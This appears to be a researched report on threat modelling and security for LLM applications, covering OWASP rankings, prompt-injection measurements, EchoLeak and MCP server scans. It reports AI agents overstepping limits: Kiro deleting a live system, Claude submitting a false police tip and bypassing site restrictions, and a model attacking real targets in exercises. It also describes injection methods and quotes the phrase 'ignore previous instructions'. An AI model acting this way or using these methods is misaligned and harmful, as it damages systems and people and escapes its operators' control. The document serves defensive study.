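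Something similar happened when Kumar and colleagues tried ADMIn with the developers of a program that finds potholes in photographs of roads. The method asked about attackers who intercept data on its way to or from the model. The developers agreed that this could happen but struck it out, because they trusted their cloud provider's security, as the IBM developers had. (ADMIn's other trial was an app that identifies plants and animals from photographs. Neither product took text prompts, so neither trial tested the method on prompt injection.)

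### Privacy as a separate exercise

STRIDE covers leaks but not the loss of privacy when a product gathers more information about people than its task needs. LINDDUN is an established method for finding both. Its name is an acronym for seven kinds of privacy threat, including linking separate pieces of data about a person, collecting more data than necessary and leaving people unaware of how their data is used.

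LINDDUN can conflict with STRIDE. Under STRIDE, the shop should keep a log so that a customer can't deny having asked for a refund, but under LINDDUN a log that ties people to everything they have written is itself a threat. A team that uses only one of the methods will miss either the reason to keep the log or the privacy threat it creates.

Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) extended the LINDDUN method to generative AI in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*. They reviewed research on privacy attacks and found 127 threats in a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holidays and company policy. Their additions to the method include *fabrication*, where a model invents personal information that others then treat as true, and interference with personal decisions. In one example, the chatbot tells an employee that it has approved a holiday and later denies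 having said so.

Both additions concern people who believe a model's output, so they cover some of what the three security methods missed. They don't cover the false promise of ninety-day returns, for example, which wouldn't count as fabrication because it isn't personal data.

Liao and colleagues then applied the extended method to a more complex assistant, with several agents that can book travel and write messages. Only nine of the 98 threats they found depended on the new categories, so a team using the original LINDDUN would have had categories for the other 89. Three specialists in privacy threat modelling did the analysis, and two industry practitioners reviewed it. The researchers designed the framework for engineers without deep knowledge of generative AI, but they haven't yet tested it with any.

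### Using a model to draft the threat model

All these methods take time and expertise, which the lamp shop's only developer may not have. Jedrzejewski and colleagues proposed in 2025 that an LLM could do much of the work. Their system, ThreMoLIA, would retrieve design documents, earlier threat models and catalogues of attacks, and an LLM would use them to draft a threat model. It would produce a new draft whenever the application's architecture changed. When they proposed it, they had only tried a simple version of the idea with ChatGPT-3.5 on one small application.

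VulnBank was a harder test of the approach. With GPT-5 and a data flow diagram, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 vulnerabilities, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool. It covered 54 with some project documentation and 52 with more. Together, the two sets of results with documentation covered 58, which is 23 more than Microsoft's tool. They included all ten vulnerabilities in the AI customer support, but these account for at most ten of the extra 23, so ThreMoLIA was also better at finding conventional vulnerabilities.

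Part of the improvement may come from better threat lists, because ThreMoLIA can draw on OWASP's LLM risks and other AI catalogues that Microsoft's tool doesn't use. The test doesn't separate the effect of the lists from that of the model. Adamov and colleagues, who developed ThreMoLIA, also point out that GPT-5's training data may have included the vulnerable applications, although they changed the names to reduce this risk.

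The scoring counted only the known vulnerabilities that each tool covered, with no penalty for irrelevant threats. The paper doesn't report how many threats each tool listed. A tool that listed five hundred might score well but be of little use to a developer with limited time to review them.

People may also accept a model's suggestions too readily. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reports a pilot study in which 41 participants judged which security threats applied to a system. The groups with access to LLM advice wrongly accepted more threats. All 21 participants who received the advice took the first answer the model gave, and only two of them had practical security experience. The researchers thought such advice might still help beginners miss fewer threats. A small team that would otherwise have no threat model may reasonably accept some false alarms,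 as long as someone eventually removes them.

### Working back from the harm

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework the team uses to record its findings. Each entry names the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. The actor may be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

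An entry for the refund assistant could therefore describe an honest customer who has bought the same lamp twice. The technique is writing an email, the weakness is that the payment code accepts either order number, and the impact is a refund on the wrong order. None of STRIDE's six categories describes this very well, because there is no attack.

The team advises testers to start with the impact and work backwards to its possible causes. To find impacts, testers ask what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that summarises patients' records can do more harm than the same model helping someone write fiction, even if the two data flow diagrams look alike. The team has also used this approach on harms that need no attacker, such as a chatbot's bad response to a user in distress.

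This approach depends on which impacts the testers can imagine. The developers in Lee and colleagues' interviews seldom brought up harms beyond their product, and they might leave out the same harms if asked to start from impacts. The approach can also miss ordinary technical faults. In one video-processing product, the red team found an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal resources with a specially made video file, without involving the model. A developer is more likely to notice such a component by going through the system piece by piece, as STRIDE requires.

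Bullwinkel and colleagues base their advice on specialists' experience and don't compare their framework with other methods or test it with ordinary developers. Still, one of their working assumptions would be easy to add to any data flow diagram: "if an LLM is supplied with untrusted input, it will produce arbitrary output."

A developer who accepts this can ask what would happen if each arrow leaving the model carried the worst possible content. In the email system, one arrow carries data the model extracted from emails, so a hostile email could corrupt the company's records. Another carries the finished report, so a customer could make a business decision based on false figures. These questions would lead the developer to the risks of output handling, excessive agency and misinformation, even without having heard of them, but not to a compromised library or a supplier's faulty model.

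## How practitioners' rankings compare with recorded incidents

Teams deciding which threats to deal with first often start with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests of AI agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's lists as a baseline, although the lists have no legal force. OWASP used to rank the risks by practitioners' votes alone, but for the edition dated August 2026 it also used records of incidents. The votes and the records give similar rankings for some risks but sharply different ones for prompt injection and misinformation.

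### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

Steve Wilson, who founded the project, described the method to ReversingLabs, a software security company. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Automated classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to categorize. In the final ranking, the votes of hundreds of practitioners counted for three quarters and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to outweigh the votes, but they thought a quarter was enough to move a risk by a tier where the votes and incidents differed widely.

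SC Media published the resulting order in an article produced with OWASP:

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input makes the model depart from the developer's intentions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaches someone who shouldn't have it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The application can do more than its task needs |
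| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | An outside model, library or dataset is compromised |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone tampers with data the model learns from or retrieves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, stops the service or lets someone copy the model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | People or programs rely on false output |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract instructions or tool descriptions they weren't meant to see |
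| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search that picks documents for the model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

A risk can fall in the ranking without becoming less dangerous. Improper output handling fell furthest, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that OWASP had widened what the category covers. Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place, as they would if excessive agency had just moved above them.

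The changes in rank also don't show how much the incident data mattered, because votes and definitions changed between editions too. Unbounded consumption rose four places after OWASP shifted its emphasis from attacks that stop a service to attacks that cost little to launch but a lot to answer. According to Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the incident data also put it higher than votes alone would have.

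### What a quarter of the weight can change

The made-up scores below show how a risk can stay first with few recorded incidents. Suppose each risk gets one score out of 100 from the votes and another from the incidents. OWASP's own formula may work differently.

| Risk | Votes | Incidents | Votes 75%, incidents 25% | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 55 |
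| Sensitive information disclosure | 80 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Excessive agency | 70 | 60 | 67.5 | 65 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 100 | 40 | 60 |

OWASP gives votes three times the weight of incidents, so prompt injection scores 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5 and ranks first of the four, although it would rank last with equal weights. Its 20-point lead over disclosure in the votes outweighs its 50-point deficit in incidents.

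When votes and incidents disagree, the ranking depends largely on how each is weighted. OWASP's choice of weights is defensible, since a year of patchy incident records is a poor reason to discard what practitioners know. But it means that prompt injection's first place in 2026 again mostly reflects the voters' opinion, and developers shouldn't treat it as confirmed by incidents.

### Where the two agree and disagree

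Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP found a close match between practitioners' perceptions and recorded incidents on sensitive information disclosure. The two also agreed on excessive agency. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sponsors the project, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that businesses can use this agreement to decide where to start. The agreement is some evidence for that, but the two measures aren't independent. Practitioners read about incidents before they vote, so a well-publicised type of failure can score highly on both.

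Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, thinks excessive agency ranks too high. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs plenty of agency to find and repair its own weaknesses. That is a reasonable warning against removing useful abilities from agents, but it doesn't really count against the ranking. OWASP's category covers only agency beyond what the task needs, and a repair agent needs permission to make repairs.

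The gap is widest for misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom but which ranks near the top in recorded incidents. Invicti suggests that many teams still judge the risk by past uses of LLMs, when a wrong answer stayed in a chat window. Now a wrong answer can trigger a tool call. Another likely reason is that OWASP is a security organisation, and its voters may not think of a false answer as a security problem when there was no attack.

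The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed raised inaccurate output more often than any other risk. Their emphasis on it was closer to the incident record than the OWASP voters' ranking was. The comparison is rough, because the developers were talking about their own agents, while some of OWASP's incidents may involve people who relied on a general chatbot.

Prompt injection, by contrast, ranked first among voters but would have missed the top ten by incidents alone, so the incident count must have had more than ten categories. Respan reports that OWASP considered adding new categories, such as attacks hidden in images and audio, before folding them into existing ones. A risk's rank depends partly on how finely the other risks are divided, so if the count still listed such attacks separately, prompt injection would have looked rarer than it was.

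### Four ways to get a low count

For a successful injection to show up in the record, someone has to attempt it, it has to work, somebody has to notice and report it, and the database has to file it as prompt injection. The count is roughly a product:

recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that somebody reports × share filed as injection

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts, of which 2% succeed. If victims report a tenth of those 200 successes, and a quarter of the 20 reports are filed in the databases under injection, the record contains five injections. It would also contain five if attackers had made only 50 attempts, a tenth had succeeded, and every success had been reported and filed correctly. Nobody could tell from the record whether 200 attacks had succeeded or only five.

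A low value for any of these factors could explain why injection ranks so low on incidents. OWASP's explanation is that few attempts succeed.

### Whether defences keep the number down

OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, thinks that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". It calls this a "defense effect". This explanation is probably at least partly right, since the best current models resist injection well in tests.

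Invicti repeats OWASP's explanation that defences keep the number of recorded injections low, but it also describes hidden instructions in images, audio and video as mostly undefended. If defences were the main reason for the low count, attacks by those routes should be succeeding and appearing in the databases. Disclosure also ranks high in the incident record even though organisations work hard to prevent leaks. This is weaker evidence against the explanation, because leaks often happen by accident and injections don't.

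Wilson's own account also casts doubt on a strong defence effect. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Defence could still be the explanation if teams were limiting the damage instead, as the lamp shop's £100 cap does. Some surely are, but prompt injection surprised at least one developer whose product reads customers' emails, so not every team has been working hard to defend against it.

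OWASP's project also has a stake in the subject. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson works for the security company Exabeam and advises readers to keep both roles in mind. The explanation may still be right, but these interests are a reason to ask for evidence, because anyone could explain a low count of almost any risk by saying that the defences must be working.

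### How often people plant instructions on the web

Perhaps few attackers have tried injecting text. Two large measurements found plenty of injected text in public places, but only a small part of it was attacks.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion of the addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After excluding matches such as tutorials and news articles, they found 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines. Only the first 12,075 came from Common Crawl, although people usually compare the combined total of roughly 15,300 with the 1.2 billion addresses.

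Website operators had put 80.6% of the instructions in the crawl on their own sites. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers, which would spoil the output of a program collecting the site's text. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect content, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. One template of the last kind was an instruction to trust the page over every other source on its subject.

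Much of this looks like site owners resisting AI systems that read their pages. Visitors had posted only 220 of the instructions, or 1.8% of those in the crawl, in places such as forums and blog comments. These are the closest match to a stranger writing to the lamp shop. An instruction can still disrupt an application it wasn't meant to attack. If an instruction on a manufacturer's website made the shop's assistant return random numbers when it looked up a bulb, the customer would get a useless answer.

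Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such instructions work, using 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of these instructions therefore fail even if the application's developer has added no specific defence against injection, which suggests that the count is low partly because the attempts are crude.

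However, the search was biased towards direct attacks because it used phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Of the injections it found, 99% tried to override the model's task directly. It could easily miss an attack in other words or another language, and it would almost certainly miss a false statement about a refund, of the kind that got past filters in Zhang and colleagues' tests. This method finds the crudest attacks most easily, and those are probably the least likely to succeed.

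### Hidden text on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, avoided that bias by searching for hidden text instead of phrases. They first tried a phrase list on a month of GitHub text, but 116 of the 123 candidates left after initial filtering were false alarms, many of them from developers discussing prompt injection. For the main study, they searched 142.7 million issues, code proposals and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026, for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent can read. LLMs sorted the hidden text, and the researchers reviewed the remaining cases by hand.

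One study found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI, about 16 per million items. It classed text as an attack only if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against that party's interests. Only 43 pieces, about one in 3.3 million items, met this definition. Another 345 were defensive, for example telling agents to keep out of sections meant for people, and 374 set the language, tone or format of AI reviewers' comments. The rest, about two thirds, were notes that projects had left for their own agents.

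The rate of hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and code proposals in four months. Projects' notes to their own agents grew fivefold over the same period, so the increase is not evidence of a surge in attacks.

The few attackers had often prepared. More than half of the attacks targeted agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated jobs. One in five attacks named the target's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. It carried out none when the hidden comments were removed from its input.

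These numbers fit the idea that few people attempt such attacks. Even if all 43 attacks had succeeded and entered OWASP's collection, they would have made up less than 1% of its 6,639 classified incidents. Both researchers work for Radware, a security company with no obvious interest in finding that attacks are rare.

But the study left out attacks in plain view, such as the invented bug reports that misled the assistant in the IBM penetration tests. Neither study covers private channels. Public web pages and GitHub don't show how many people send hostile emails to refund assistants, where a successful attack might pay better.

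### Attacks that nobody reports

An agent compromised by prompt injection often appears to be doing its normal work, and the monitoring in the IBM tests raised no alarm. If the lamp shop's assistant refunds £60 to someone with a convincing story, the payment looks like any other refund. But a customer who gets a false answer about returns finds out when the shop refuses to take the lamp back, and may well complain in public.

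Even a victim who notices an incident may have nowhere suitable to report it, since a vulnerability database may not accept a case without faulty code. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* lists several other collections, including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and Sightline, a database of vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. These collections cover different things, so any ranking by incidents depends on which databases the researchers combine and how many records each one contributes. A ranking based mostly on Sightline would almost certainly put supply chain risks near the top.

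Misinformation ranks near the top of OWASP's collection, but it might have ranked quite differently with another mix of sources. A false answer rarely qualifies as a software vulnerability, so most of the misinformation incidents presumably came from the database of AI harms.

### Causes filed under their consequences

An incident can also be recorded in the database under another category. Suppose someone sends the refund assistant an email that makes it reply with another customer's address. The cause is prompt injection, the assistant had access to more records than it needed, and the result is a disclosure. If the database allows only one category per incident, any of the three could be a reasonable choice. The incident may be more likely to be reported as a disclosure, because the customer whose address leaked knows about the leak but not its cause.

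A diagram in OWASP's own document shows this overlap. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, describes it as arranging the ten risks in rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system, and the middle ring contains things that make an attack worse, including excessive agency. The centre contains three final impacts, apparently disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

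Final impacts tend to rank higher in the incident record than in practitioners' votes. This was true of misinformation and unbounded consumption, while disclosure of sensitive information ranked high in both. Prompt injection, which is a way into a system, was the risk that ranked far lower in the record than in the vote. One would expect this pattern if people mostly recorded what happened and not why. Excessive agency fits less neatly, because it isn't a final impact and still ranked high in the record. But the category can include hijacked agents as well as agents that simply made mistakes.

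The vulnerability records that Ma and colleagues studied show the same pattern. When a program ran code that a model had written, an attacker might have used prompt injection to make the model write that code, but the record is about the program that ran it.

Filing can't explain the whole pattern, because misinformation would probably be common in any fair count. Models give some wrong answers in ordinary use, without an attacker. Still, filing explains more of the pattern than the other three explanations do, while the scarcity of attempts is best supported by direct measurements. OWASP's explanation is weaker on both counts, though it may be true of well-defended products.

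### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The easiest check would use records OWASP already has. Two people could go through a few hundred of the classified incidents and separately record the cause, the weakness that let it do damage, and the consequence. If prompt injection turned out to be behind many incidents filed as disclosure or excessive agency, the way incidents are filed would explain much of the gap between the rankings and the recorded incidents. The reviewers should also look at the 1,075 incidents, about 14% of the total, that OWASP set aside for lack of detail. Injection incidents may be overrepresented among them if victims often can't tell what caused a failure.

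To test the defence effect, researchers would need companies' logs of failed attacks. If teams are stopping many attackers, the logs should show many failures, and products with weak defences should have more successful injections than well-defended products that receive similar input. If the logs were nearly empty and the weakly defended products had few successful injections, a shortage of attackers would be the better explanation. Researchers could use decoy inboxes connected to harmless agents to count attempts by email, which the web and GitHub studies can't measure.

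Unreported attacks are the hardest to count. An auditor would have to search the tool-call records of randomly chosen deployers, including those who believed nothing had gone wrong. This would work only where the deployer had kept the records.

### The risk to one application

Better data would improve the ranking, but the lamp shop's developer still couldn't use it to work out how likely an attack on the shop is. Voters judge the risks to LLM applications in general, and their votes put those risks in order without giving a rate for any of them. The first risk could be slightly more dangerous than the second or a hundred times more dangerous.

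Incident counts don't show how many applications were in use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million document summarisers produce 500 recorded cases of misinformation in a year, while 1,000 agents that can make payments produce 50 recorded injections. Misinformation leads the count ten to one, but there was one recorded case for every 2,000 summarisers and one for every 20 payment agents. The owner of a payment agent who relied on the count would badly underestimate the risk of injection. The count also ignores severity, so a wrong opening time has the same weight as an emptied bank account.

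Eric sensibly concludes from OWASP's diagram that there is no standard order for fixing the ten risks, because a team first has to decide which impact its system can least tolerate. For a tool that answers staff questions from documents the company wrote, the least tolerable impact may be a false answer, and injection could reasonably come well down the list. The lamp shop's assistant reads email from anyone and can send money, so its developer has good reason to put injection near the top. If the developer removed the refund tool, false promises to customers might well become the bigger worry.

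## What incident reports and scans of deployed systems show

A count of incidents leaves out most of what a developer could learn from each one, such as what the builders were relying on and what they changed afterwards. For a few incidents, the company that built the application or the researcher who found the flaw has published an account that covers these points. Scans of deployed systems give rates for thousands of products but show little about what the developers were thinking.

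### An email that could make Copilot leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files, internal websites and chat history and adding what it finds to the model's input. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with confidential documents. Instructions in the email would then lead the model to write an answer that made the employee's browser send confidential details to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

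As protection, Microsoft used a filter to detect injections before they reached the model, removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, and let the web page load content only from approved addresses. The email got past the filter because it read like instructions to the employee. The link removal missed some links, and the approved addresses included a Microsoft service that could pass data to an outsider.

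The design also suggests that Copilot's developers assumed outsiders couldn't reach it because only employees could use it, but anyone could send email to the mailboxes it searched. The lamp shop would make the same mistake if it gave staff an assistant that searched the shared inbox and considered the assistant safe because customers couldn't open it.

Ravia's team at Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, notes that no attacker is known to have used the flaw.

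Aim sold protection against this kind of attack, and Ravia presents EchoLeak as a breakthrough. Willison, in a commentary also called *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Willison says a system is in danger whenever it combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, and a developer could have seen that from its list of features without knowing about this attack. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, and current models resist injection much better, but the combination is still common.

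### A deletion that Amazon attributed to its staff

Kiro is an AI coding tool from Amazon that can change running systems. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had let Kiro work without oversight the previous December. It decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used, which caused a 13-hour outage. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review their changes.

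Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

The two accounts agree on more than the dispute suggests. Amazon accepts that somebody had set up a role with the wrong access, and it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Kiro's builders seem to have expected users to set its limits. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that users choose which actions Kiro can take and that it asks for authorisation by default. If engineers did let Kiro work without oversight, that default didn't protect them.

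Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the system by hand. But an engineer who has permission to delete a live system usually knows when not to do it, so excess permissions may go unnoticed for years. An agent with the same permissions may treat deletion as a reasonable way to finish its task. The incident fits OWASP's definition of excessive agency, whether the fault lies with Kiro or the person who configured the role.

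The Decoder also reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may well be true, but a developer would also want to know whether agents make different mistakes and how large those mistakes are.

### Practice tasks on real websites

In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later.

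Practising on a web page is harmless if the model only reads the page, but submitting a form has the same effect in a test as in ordinary use. Whoever designed the task seems to have assumed that the practice would be harmless.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions by Claude into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, which is probably fair as a measure of damage, although the police pointed out that homicide cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

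The tasks were ordinary, such as searching the web, filling in forms and collecting data, and no attacker was involved. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, explains that most cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

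This weakens the argument that lists of forbidden commands at least prevent accidents. An agent that looks for another route when a command is blocked may find the same gaps an attacker would, even if no one intends harm.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. According to the Korean summary, the company thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It also accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day, so a product can't depend on careful instructions alone.

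### Exercises that were not simulations

Anthropic considers those cases much less severe than the incidents from cybersecurity evaluations that it reported earlier in the year. In those evaluations, it told models to carry out attacks as an exercise, but the models were not in a simulation, so their actions could do real harm. The set-up relied on the exercise staying inside its test environment.

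To test whether a model would stop once it realised that its target was real, Anthropic edited the record of an incident to include stronger signs of a real target. Claude Mythos 5 attacked anyway, though it recognised that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow in scope, because they never departed from the exercise and sometimes tried to stop it. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

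Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent evaluations and found mistakes in how it had configured its isolated environments. Models had used some of these mistakes, but had not compromised outside systems.

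### Model Context Protocol servers

Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have large security teams. Many other developers connect models to tools with far less security help, often by installing software written by strangers.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect LLM applications to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools in this standard form. If the lamp shop wanted its assistant to track parcels, the developer could install an existing server for the courier's system instead of writing a new tool:

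1. The shop's application connects to the server and asks what tools it offers.
2. The server returns a name, a plain-English description and an input format for each tool.
3. The application adds this list to the model's input.
4. When the model requests one of the tools, the application passes the request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

A local server runs on the user's machine, usually with access to the same files as the user, and outsiders can't reach it over the internet. A remote server has a web address, and anyone who finds it can use the server's tools unless the server requires credentials. Both kinds add text from the server's author to the model's input at step 3, so a malicious author could hide instructions in a tool's description. Security researchers call this *tool poisoning*.

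### Missing authentication and exposed tools

Three large studies have measured these servers. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected the listings of six online marketplaces. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, contacted live servers on the internet in July 2026. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected every entry in the official public registry in August 2026 and scanned the available source code.

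| Study | Servers examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 valid servers from marketplace listings | 11.2% had code that might call sensitive functions |
| Padilla | 414 tested, out of 640 confirmed | 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access |
| Padilla | 464 confirmed in one of four scans | 106 (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential |
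| Kraishan | 14,353 with source code, out of 21,643 | 9.57% appeared to be exposed without authentication, or 6.83% after correction for false alarms |

Padilla sometimes describes the 91.8% as servers without authentication, but many of them could have used another method, such as a secret key. The 23% is a better estimate of how many of the servers were open, but the sample excludes servers that demanded credentials from the start, because a server had to complete an initial exchange with Padilla's scanner to be included. The study shows that many open servers exist but can't show what share of all servers they make up.

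Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to let users run operating system commands without authentication. A single server can have several such tools, so the number of servers may be lower. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and sent only harmless test commands. Even if only a small fraction of them work as described, that would be worrying, because anyone who can use such a tool can probably take over the machine it runs on.

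Kraishan's rate is much lower partly because the study covers a different population. The registry includes many servers that people run locally. Kraishan also checked 42 findings of each common type by hand. Thirty of the missing authentication findings were real, but only seven of the command injection findings were, which cut the estimated rate of command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. Padilla verified the 68 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers but did not measure the accuracy of the broader automated counts, so those counts need more caution.

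The two studies also differ on tool poisoning. Padilla's automated checks flagged 47 of the 414 servers, while Kraishan found no case in 14,353. Kraishan's scanner would miss disguised instructions, and Padilla's category is wider, so neither figure shows how common the attack is. Kraishan calls tool poisoning the most discussed attack specific to MCP, and a developer who had read only about it might overlook the more ordinary problem of a server that anyone can use.

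Many of the live servers may have been experiments, since 193 of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July had disappeared three days later. But only nine of the 41 that Padilla had rated critical disappeared, so the riskiest servers tended to stay online longer.

### Changes after installation

Suppose the lamp shop's developer carefully reads the courier server's description on Monday, then installs the server. If its author changes what the server does on Tuesday, the shop's assistant may start using the new version without anyone noticing.

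Kraishan looked for such changes in the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address, and 40.6% had made at least one *silent* change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because any rewritten description counts as a silent change, even a corrected typo. Descriptions changed in 36.4% of the servers, so these edits probably account for most of the total. A more serious change affected 370 servers (4.2%), which kept their name in the registry but moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine. But the protocol doesn't notify applications that already use such a server, and the registry can't distinguish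 a routine move from a takeover.

The study also misses what may be the most important changes. The registry doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, so an author could change the instructions that the model reads, or what a tool does, without leaving a trace there. The true rate of harmful changes could be well below 40.6% or above 4.2%, and the registry's data can't narrow it down.

A server's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. Kraishan found serious-looking flaws in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second least popular tenth, but the rate rose and fell in between. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of such a flaw. Kraishan attributes both the changes and the flaws to an immature development process, which seems more likely than one causing the other.

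### Old web flaws reached through model output

Applications turn model output into database commands, web pages and documents, as well as tool requests. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examined eight familiar web vulnerabilities that an attacker can reach through such output. In each, a conventional component acts on the text it receives. For example, a database might run a command that a model wrote, or a browser might run code in a chatbot's answer.

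The study draws on documented cases for five of the eight vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. The researchers constructed the other three by analogy. They built an application to test one of these three, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. They tried five attack scenarios on seven models and found large differences between the models. A more resistant model therefore lowers the risk, but the flaw remains in the application, and a later change of model could expose it again.

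The study shows that these routes exist but doesn't measure how often deployed products have them. Padilla's published cases show that at least some do. One server processed documents and had a tool that would fetch any web address. Its builder apparently expected requests for ordinary documents, but Padilla found signs that the tool could reach an internal cloud service that provides credentials. The maintainer then limited the tool to approved sites. Padilla inferred this access from how long the server took to respond and retrieved no credentials, so the case is strong evidence that a check was missing but weaker evidence of what an attacker would have gained.

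Most web developers know not to trust what a user types, but they may trust a model's version of it because model output looks a lot like the application's own data. It comes from a service the developer chose and pays for, in reply to a prompt the developer wrote. It often has the format the developer asked for, which makes it easy to mistake a well-formed value for a safe one. The output also doesn't show which words came from the system prompt and which came from a stranger's email.

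Developers also usually put the check in the wrong place. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant summarises complaints for a web page that staff use. The developer might check each incoming email for harmful code and find none, because the email only describes the code in plain English. The model then writes the code into the summary, and the browser runs it. Checking the email can't catch code that the model hasn't written yet, so the page has to handle the summary as untrusted input, just like the email.

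### What developers left undone and what they believed

A scan can show that a server has no authentication, but not why. One developer might have thought that nobody would find the address, while another knew the risk and meant to add a login before launch. A third might have put the server behind a firewall, which a scan of source code can't detect. These developers need different help, and only the first would learn anything new from a warning that strangers could find the server.

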